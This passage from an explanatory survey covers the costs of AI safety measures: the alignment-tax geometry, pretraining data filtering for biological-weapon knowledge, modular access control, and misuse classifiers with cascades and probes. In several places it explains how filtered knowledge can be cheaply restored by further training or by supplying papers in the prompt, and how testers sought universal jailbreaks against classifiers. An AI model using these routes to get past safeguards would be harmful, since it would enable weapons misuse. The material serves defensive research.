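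The tax rate τ (tau) measures how much of the safety direction *v* lies within the capability subspace. It equals the squared length of *v*'s projection onto that subspace, which is like the shadow an object casts on a floor. If there is only one skill, at an angle α to the safety direction, the projection has length |cos α|, so τ is cos² α.

If training changes the skill by ΔC, the largest possible safety gain ΔS is

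ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(*B*² − ΔC²).

If the skill must stay unchanged (ΔC = 0), the safety gain is *B* sin α, which equals *B*√(1 − τ). The second formula also holds for any number of skills if all of them must stay unchanged.

With a budget of 1 and an angle of 80 degrees, τ is about 0.03 and the developer can gain about 0.98 in safety without weakening the skill, so protecting the skill sacrifices almost no safety. At 30 degrees, τ is 0.75 and that gain is only 0.5.

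### The missing sign

Squaring the cosine discards its sign, and the sign determines whether safety training helps or harms the skill. The table assumes a budget of 1. Its last column also assumes that the developer uses the whole budget on safety and ignores the skill.

| Angle | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with the skill held fixed | Change in the skill after a pure safety step |
|---|---|---|---|
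| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.87 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 0.98 | +0.17 |
| 100° | 0.03 | 0.98 | −0.17 |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

When the safety and skill directions are 30 degrees apart, a step that leaves the skill unchanged gains 0.5 in safety. A pure safety step is better on both counts, gaining 1 in safety and 0.87 in the skill. The developer only has to choose between that step and ones that favour the skill more, up to a gain of 1 in the skill and 0.87 in safety, so the choice changes either gain by at most 0.13. At 150 degrees the tax rate is the same, but a pure safety step lowers the skill by 0.87.

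At zero degrees the equation becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and the skill rise together, yet Young describes the trade-off there as unavoidable. It is unavoidable at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young's description would be right if the arrow pointed towards harm instead of safety, because removing the harm would then remove the skill. Elsewhere, Young recognises that the tax can be negative and shows that improving a skill can add to safety when the two directions agree. The mistake is therefore in the tax rate and its interpretation, not in the equation.

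There is some experimental evidence that the sign matters. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) extracted directions for seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then pushed each model along one behaviour's direction and measured the effect on another, 1,176 times in all. The cosine between two directions predicted the effect weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Without the signs, the correlation fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Raj did not measure how safety affects skills, but the result suggests that an unsigned tax rate would lose most of the information in the angle.

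One repair is to require only that the skill does not get worse. The largest safety gain that doesn't harm the skill is then the full budget *B* at any angle up to 90 degrees, and *B*√(1 − τ) beyond that. This change can matter a lot with several skills. Suppose two skills lie in the same plane as the safety direction, at 80 and 100 degrees from it and 20 degrees from each other. Each has a tax rate of 0.03, but together they span the plane, so their joint tax rate is 1 and no safety gain is possible if both must stay fixed. If they only have to avoid getting worse, the developer can still gain 0.98*B* in safety, and the first skill improves by 0.34*B*.

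Young also applies the geometry to conflicts between two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and concludes that holding a skill fixed can improve the trade-off between them. This is consistent with the restricted-set result because Young measures each gain as a share of the largest gain still possible. Holding a skill fixed only removes options, so it can't increase the best achievable gain, but it can raise that share by lowering the maximum. Suppose the two goals are at 90 degrees and the skill has a cosine of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. Holding the skill fixed lowers the maximum from 1 to 0.87, while the best equal gain stays at 0.71 and so rises from 71% to 82% of the maximum.

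### Wider models

Young splits the tax rate into two parts. One part is irreducible and comes from skills that are related to safety whatever the model's size. Persuasive writing may be one such skill, since the ability to model readers' beliefs and choose emotional framing can also be used to manipulate them. Knowledge of chemistry may be another, because it also helps people make dangerous compounds.

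The other part of the tax rate comes from accidental overlap. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions of unrelated concepts overlap slightly. If *m* unrelated skills point in random directions in a model of width *d* (the number of dimensions), their overlap with safety adds about *m*/*d* to the tax rate. With 100 such skills, that is 0.024 at a width of 4,096 and 0.006 at a width of 16,384.

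The accidental part shrinks only if the number of unrelated skills grows more slowly than the width. If wider models learn proportionally more skills, so that *m* is always a tenth of *d*, it stays at about 0.1 however large the model becomes. It's not obvious which case applies, because developers usually build larger models to give them more skills.

Young suggests that developers plot each skill's tax rate against the width of the model. If the rate falls, the overlap is accidental and larger models will reduce it. If it levels off above zero, Young would call the trade-off fundamental. But because of the squaring, a rate that levels off above zero could also mean that safety and the skill permanently help each other.

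### Assumptions and missing experiments

The theory depends on several assumptions, most of which Young acknowledges:

- Models encode safety and skills as straight directions, and safety needs only one direction or a few.
- The safety direction captures what people actually mean by safety.
- Training changes the model only a little. After larger changes, the directions themselves may rotate.
- One average shift represents the effect on all inputs. The theory therefore does not cover attackers who search for the worst input, and Young expects the tax to be higher for them.
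- Unrelated concepts overlap roughly at random, which the prediction about wider models needs.

Young's paper contains no experiments. Young shows that five earlier findings fit the theory, but says they are not evidence for it because many other theories would fit them too. One of the five comes from *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), which restricts safety training to changes that should leave general abilities alone. This method reduced performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks but by more on mathematics and coding. Young infers that those two skills have higher tax rates, although nobody had measured the angles. A proper test would measure the angles and predict the loss for each skill before training the model.

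*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) supports the general idea that the tax differs by task. It trained a model on preferences and found a loss of 0.55 points on extracting information, 3.52 on writing structured data and 30.16 on a routing task. But it attributes these differences to how well each task's format matched the training data, an explanation that doesn't require geometry. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) comes closer to supporting the theory, since its case studies link greater overlap with capability directions to greater losses, but there are only a few of them.

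The angle also can't explain every loss. Xie and colleagues removed much of the damage to reasoning by rewording the safety examples. The tax rate describes the model before training, so it was the same for both wordings. The theory can account for this result by treating the original wording as an inefficient use of the budget. But then it describes only the best possible training run, and much of the measured tax would come from runs that fall short of it.

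### Overlapping training data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, look for the conflict in the training data instead. They study the reverse order, in which a developer takes a model that is already aligned and trains it for a task such as coding. To preserve safety, the developer mixes in safety examples with a weight λ. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss on the task is at most

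λ × (the sum, over prompts that occur in both datasets, of each prompt's share of the safety data × how much the two datasets' answers to it differ).

Suppose λ is 0.5, shared prompts make up 10% of the safety data, and their answers differ by 2 on the paper's scale. The loss on the task is then at most 0.1. If the datasets have no prompts in common, the loss is zero.

This result is more optimistic than Young's because it assumes away the problem Young studies. The proof requires a model that can learn any behaviour on one set of prompts without affecting its behaviour on another, but real models use the same parameters for both. The theorems also give only upper limits on the losses, so they cannot show that some loss is unavoidable, despite the word "fundamental" in the title.

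In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues used Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4, as their "safety data", and measured safety by how well the model predicted those answers. The loss on the task was smallest when they trained the model to edit code, which has little in common with Orca, and larger when they trained it on general instructions. Increasing λ improved the safety measure and worsened performance on the task. A second strategy, keeping the parameters close to those of the aligned model, preserved the safety measure but restricted learning more. These experiments show how a model forgets one set of instructions while learning another, but provide little evidence about harmful requests.

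*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) did measure harmful answers in this setting. It tested SafeLoRA, a method for keeping a model safe while training it for a task. SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but consistently less capable. Results for Qwen models were mixed, and one became both less safe and less accurate on a science dataset.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

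The closest practical counterpart to Young's cost-free gain is the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, called orthogonal gradient projection. At each step of training, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the errors on the current examples. The method

1. calculates reference gradients on 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones;
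2. calculates the gradient for the safety examples;
3. removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the reference gradients;
4. updates the model with what remains.

If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only reference gradient points along the first axis, the update uses (0, 4), which is four fifths as long as the original. Young's formula gives the same fraction for a tax rate of 0.36, but this is only an analogy, because these vectors describe changes to the parameters and Young's describe the model's internal representation. The method also has the same problem with sign, since it removes the first component even when that component would have made the model more helpful.

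The researchers trained two models on 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals, first by imitation and then by comparing refusals with unsafe answers. The table gives scores in per cent, where higher is better.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Safety training | With projection | Qwen2.5 7B: before | Safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing toxic requests from real chats | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
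| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| General knowledge | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Short factual questions | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The results for Qwen are more convincing than those for Llama. Projection recovered nearly all of the 12 points Qwen lost on following instructions, and the model remained about as safe. For Llama, projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost, but the model refused far fewer toxic requests, so projection may have worked partly by weakening the safety training.

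The headline result is less informative. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports that, compared with ordinary safety training, projection raised the average gain over ten benchmarks from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. These figures average relative changes, so a test with tiny scores can dominate them. Without the short factual questions, Llama's average gain would be lower with projection (28.6%) than with ordinary safety training (31.4%).

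Projection also increased training time in the imitation stage, from 109 to 176 minutes. The older remedy of mixing in general examples took 245 minutes, and on Llama it undid most of the increase in refusals. After both stages, the model refused only 17.6% of the toxic requests.

Two of the paper's smaller experiments bear on Young's theory. In one, the researchers calculated the reference gradients only once, at the start, and projection protected factual accuracy and instruction-following much less well. The relevant directions evidently change during training, which makes it harder to predict the tax from measurements made beforehand. In the other, they replaced both reference sets with 200 mathematics problems. Factual accuracy still recovered from 0.8% to 3.4%, almost as well as with the original sets. This is hard to explain if each skill has its own direction that needs its own protection.

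Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether a separate safety direction exists. They took five Llama and Qwen models and identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the parameters. They then trained the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced ability faster and harmfulness at a similar rate. Any training along the alignment directions seems to have a large effect, whether useful or harmful. Young's theory could still be right if the true safety direction is somewhere else, but developers would have to find it before they could calculate a tax rate.

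Protecting some skills does not protect the rest, either. When Raj chose pushes that kept the loss on three general tests within 3 points, accuracy on school mathematics still fell by about 10 points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

### How the work of alignment grows with size

In October 2026, Canale published measurements of how the effort of making a model safe grows with its size. He preregistered the analysis, fixing it in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. He describes the effort with a power law, proportional to *N*^*a* for a model with *N* parameters. If *a* is 0.5, a model ten times larger needs about three times as much computing to correct. Training the larger model typically takes at least ten times as much computing as training the smaller one, so correction takes up a smaller share of the total.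 If *a* is above 1, the share grows.

Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, until their rate of bad answers fell to a fixed target. He required that accuracy on a general knowledge test drop by no more than 2 points. The ranges in the table account for his running several analyses.

| Problem to correct | Exponent *a* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
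| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's views | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

For the first two problems, the burden of correction shrank relative to the size of the model, and the same happened with Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The third result is too uncertain to classify. In a separate reanalysis of public data, Canale found an exponent of 0.60 for making small text classifiers resist attacks. This took about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest classifier and 0.03% for the largest.

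The encouraging exponents come mostly from the smaller models. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent for false answers was 0.63, with a range that includes 1. Larger models also started with fewer false answers, so they needed a smaller reduction. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, and he could no longer rule out that effort grows in proportion to size.

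These results do not test Young's tax rate directly, because Canale measured the training needed to reach a target and only capped the loss of ability. A larger model might need fewer examples because its safety and capability directions overlap less, or because it learns faster. There is some indirect evidence about the tax itself from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which failed to reach the targets for false answers and stated wishes in five of six runs because it lost too much general knowledge. Young's theory predicts more accidental damage in narrower models, but the Qwen models also differ in depth and training, so width may not be the cause.

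## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Safety training changes how a model uses what it has already learned, and anyone who has the model's parameters can often undo the change with a little more training. Developers can instead leave dangerous material, such as papers on biological weapons, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because their developers can't screen requests or recall copies. But many of the same documents also teach useful biology.

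### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. The models differed only in which documents the researchers left out. The full filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. To make the list, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on subjects such as dual-use virology. The researchers then discarded terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers.
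2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, estimates how likely it is that a flagged document contains dangerous knowledge. The researchers removed the document if any part of it scored above about 1%.

The keyword search flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed all of them. In a shorter final phase of training, which used more scientific text, the strict version removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage version removed 4.96%. Every model still trained on the same number of tokens, because the researchers repeated some of the remaining documents.

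Building and running the two-stage filter added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed to train one model. Filtering added about 18% to the machine time, since it occupied 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. But a developer has to filter a dataset only once and can then train many models on it.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless themselves but draw on related knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model doesn't see the options, and they check which of the four answers it rates as most probable. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

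| Filter | Dangerous knowledge, options shown | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only, then both stages for the final data | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

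The filtered models did little better than guessing when the options were hidden, but kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. The strict filter lowered general knowledge scores by 1.7 points, and the mixed version left them almost unchanged.

The higher averages in the last two rows don't show that filtering makes a model better. Most of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The mixed version scored 54.1% on it and the unfiltered model 47.1%. Elsewhere the paper reports 51.9% for the unfiltered model on the same test, so a large part of the difference may be noise.

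### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared several classifiers on synthetic documents. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of harmful content, but running it on the whole dataset would have been too expensive, so they used a much smaller model they had trained for the task. They also tried having Sonnet check the documents that the small model flagged. A language model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on everything, perhaps because real documents differ from the synthetic ones.

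Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose at this setting, but the mathematics results were noisy. They describe the model only as medium-sized and don't report the share of documents removed or how much computation the filter used. They did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

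The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge, and the filtered model had two thirds as much. This result is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* that a developer can remove most of a model's dangerous knowledge without losing anything else.

### Whether the loss is really zero

O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", but that claim doesn't cover related subjects such as ordinary biology. Only four of the 57 topics in MMLU are about biology, genetics or virology. If a model scored 10 points lower on all four, its average would fall by just 0.7 points, assuming each topic counts equally. A general benchmark can therefore miss a loss that a biologist would notice at once. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic made their filter more aggressive, the main damage was to ordinary chemistry and biology.

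Both teams also replaced the missing text, O'Brien and colleagues by repeating documents and Chen and colleagues by drawing on a larger pool. Filtering has little downside when there is plenty of other text to train on, but it would have more in a specialised field where good documents are scarce.

More sensitive measurements suggest that the loss outside the filtered subject is tiny. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the data. In a model with 650 million parameters, this raised a standard measure of prediction error by 0.161 for viral proteins. For other proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and a statistical test ruled out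 a change larger than 0.02. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant drop in performance, which can also happen when a test is too noisy.

Filtering text has produced similar results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to mark individual tokens instead of discarding whole documents. In one method, training ignored the model's errors on the marked tokens. A second method also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. With the second method, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one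 thirtieth of the computing.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. At equal prediction error on medical text, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did. But very aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

So the intervention does little damage to a model's knowledge of distant subjects, but general benchmarks measure little of the damage to neighbouring ones. Developers also have trouble finding the best setting, because they must train a new model to test each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. The computing contract for the training runs in *Deep Ignorance* was $476,000, and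 those models were far smaller than commercial ones. Companies could run larger tests, but Stella Biderman, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune (2025) that they are "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training.

### The cost to legitimate biology

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge of virology is also less useful to vaccine developers. Protein models show this directly. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering the training data lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins. Most of that loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at this prediction for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. If that trend continues, virologists will lose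 more to filtering as models improve.

Some of the loss is unnecessary, because filters also remove harmless text. On O'Brien and colleagues' labelled test documents, the keyword search caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was dangerous. Even the two-stage filter removed a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and a programmer's question about protecting code from being copied. The researchers had deliberately set the classifier to remove too much. With a cut-off of 50% instead of 1%, it would have removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage, about a ninth of what the keyword search flagged. A better classifier could keep most of this harmless text, but documents that are both dangerous and useful would still have to be removed.

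### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models on biology papers related to the dangerous topics. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

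Overcoming this resistance costs little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate one such training run costs about $50. They restored their own largest model's performance on viral proteins for less than $80, using public data. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main expense would be good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That may be true for secret laboratory techniques, but the cost of data offers little protection where the relevant papers or sequences are already public.

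Supplying the knowledge in the prompt is easier still. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. Their filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, because filtering had not made them worse at reading. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

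These weaknesses also limit how much filtering hinders honest users. A vaccine laboratory can restore the missing knowledge by training an open-weight model on its own papers or putting them in the prompt, but an attacker can do the same. The easier this is, the less protection the filter gives. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can avoid this tradeoff by giving only vetted users access to a database of dangerous papers, but it must again tell honest users from attackers.

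### Knowledge in removable modules

A developer that wants to offer several levels of access could train a separate filtered model for each, but that multiplies the cost of training. It could instead train one model and confine the dangerous knowledge to a part that can be switched off. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this technique and tested it on virology in a model with 700 million parameters. After the researchers removed the virology part and retrained the model on some virology text, its prediction error was still 0.182 higher on dangerous biology and 0.032 higher on general web text.

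In Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, each layer of the network has a main part and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Training works as follows:

1. General text updates the main part. Sometimes a random module is also active, so that the main part learns to work with or without it.
2. Text on a sensitive subject, such as virology, always updates that subject's module but updates the main part only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
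3. After training, the developer switches on the modules that a given user may have.

The team trained models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Training a separate filtered model for each of five access levels would take five times as much computing as training one model with modules. The single model nearly matched the separate models in both the knowledge it retained and the knowledge it lost, but used up to 10% more active parameters in the layers with modules. It could also give users access to any combination of the four subjects.

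Modules did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With labels on only half the data, the filtered models still predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Models with their modules switched off did only as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60%. Even that may overstate how much forbidden knowledge remained, because Roland and colleagues suspect that much of a small model's success at predicting any text comes from general knowledge of language. In their tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal worked better in larger models.

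Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the loss of efficiency from a similar method more directly. They removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, their model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, but it learned general knowledge 6% more slowly than a model trained normally. On a $100 million training run, that would be a loss of $6 million. A loss of this size could easily go undetected on benchmarks as noisy as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

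### Harms that need general skill

Filtering works best when the harm depends on rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it is much less useful against tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. They tested a model that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to corrupt with further training than an unfiltered model, and easier to corrupt with examples in the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

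General skills are a harder case, because the developer wants to keep them. Breaking into a computer takes many of the same abilities as fixing its software, so a filter that removed those abilities would also make the model a worse programmer. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that modules may not cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Filters that work today may also become less effective as models become more capable. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as their models grew, but they warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that slip through, or from a few examples found with a search tool.

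## Classifiers that screen for misuse

A company that runs its model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and control who uses that knowledge. A classifier scores how likely each request and answer is to be harmful, and the company blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The checks use computing power on every exchange and block some harmless requests by mistake.

### Thresholds

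Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier from the company Reflection AI on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about computer security. At one threshold, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%.

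Harmful requests are rare in practice, so false positives matter more than these percentages suggest. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, the lower threshold would catch 11 more of the 100 harmful ones and block about 37,000 more harmless ones. (The real number would be smaller, because most users ask about subjects that are easier to tell apart from an attack.)

A better classifier separates harmful and harmless text more clearly, so it can both miss less harmful text and flag less harmless text. In another test, on long sessions with AI agents, Alfano and colleagues set their classifier and a general-purpose model, Kimi K3, to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of the harmful passages, and their classifier caught 93.1%. With a slightly higher threshold, their classifier could produce fewer false positives and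 still catch more harmful passages than Kimi K3, though less than 93.1% of them.

### Anthropic's first system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that Anthropic built against people seeking help with weapons of mass destruction. The "constitution" is a written list of rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. Language models wrote examples of both kinds, and the team trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

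The team first built a very strict prototype. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, so the company could not have sold it.

For the next version, the team described harmless content in more detail and used a smaller model as the classifier. They then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. They were therefore maximizing safety under a usefulness constraint, the reverse of the earlier examples. Describing harmless subjects also improved safety, raising the classifiers' ability to catch attacks by over 40% at the same false-positive limits, because they could distinguish harmful from harmless content more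 precisely.

The new system blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the inference cost (the cost of the computing needed to answer requests) by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so nearly all the added cost came from a second model processing the same long input.

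The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, notes that the increase was not statistically significant. These classifiers screened only for chemical weapons. When the team applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

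### Checking the question and answer together

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues improved the system in several steps (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). They paid testers to attack each version and counted serious failures, meaning techniques that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The old system checked questions and answers separately, but an answer can look harmless by itself even when the question makes its purpose clear. The first step was to have a new classifier check the answer together with the question. Serious failures fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand test queries, and refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.038% of real traffic. But the safeguard needed about 50% more computation, because a larger model checked the answers.

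### Escalation instead of refusal

The team put a small classifier in front of the large one to reduce computation. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the large classifier, which decides whether to refuse.

Suppose the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the large one uses 3, and a tenth of exchanges go on to the large one. The average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 if the large classifier checked everything. The small classifier accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of the compute used, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report.

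Escalation also allows the first stage to be oversensitive. Customers would not accept a classifier that refused 10% of their requests, but the cascade refuses a harmless request only if the second stage also flags it. It refused 0.036% of traffic, or about one in 280 of the exchanges that reached the second stage.

The drawback is that the cascade catches a harmful request only if both stages flag it. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. An attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the large one. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests.

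The cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single large classifier it replaced. A newer model and more efficient software accounted for a factor of about three, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about two.

### Reusing the model's own computation

The first stage accounted for 77% of the computation, so sending less traffic to the second could save at most 23%. The team replaced the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the main model's activations, the numbers its layers already compute while processing text. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For an example model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

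In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such a probe did about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% as much computing as the main model. However, nobody had yet tested the probes against attackers targeting them directly.

In the final system, the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute in the example falls from 1.3 to 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about 8 times less. The paper reports the same reduction. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the large classifier, with slightly more weight on the probe. The combination catches more attacks than either one alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

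| Safeguard | Computing, relative to the first row | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer checked separately | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer checked together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the last row is a share of the old safeguard's computing, not of the model's. If the old safeguard added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add about 0.8%. Anthropic similarly estimates an increase of roughly 1% for traffic to its model Claude Opus 4.

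The final system is better than the first in every column. It refuses 14 more requests per 100,000 than the cascade, but is better in at least one other column. The final system and the cascade protected different models, and the difference in refusals might be due to the traffic.

Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, comparing the final 0.050% with the 0.38 points from 2025. The 2025 figure came from a different version of the classifiers and a small sample. Compared with the first row of the table, refusals fell by about a third.

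The failure rates are based on very few cases. Testers found 13 serious failures in the first system, 2 in the second, 5 in the cascade and 1 in the final system. At the cascade's rate, the 198,000 queries sent to the final system would have produced 1.7 failures on average, so finding only one is weak evidence that the final system is safer than the cascade. The evidence that the newer systems improved on the first is stronger, because testers found 8 failures in 993,000 queries to the three newer systems, and the first system's rate would have produced about 19.

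### Probes at other companies

Google DeepMind obtained similar results with classifiers that screen for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows requests with a low probe score, blocks those with a high score, and sends the rest to a language model. When the language model handled about 8% of the cases, the error rate was lower than with either the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty was large. Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

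Probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. Kramár and colleagues largely fixed this with new designs, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A probe that needs very little arithmetic can still slow a service down. Alfano and colleagues measured this with 64 people using a model at once. When the probe shared the model's four graphics processors, the service produced 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the drop in output to 0.6%, but that meant paying for five processors instead of four.

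### Chemists and other specialists

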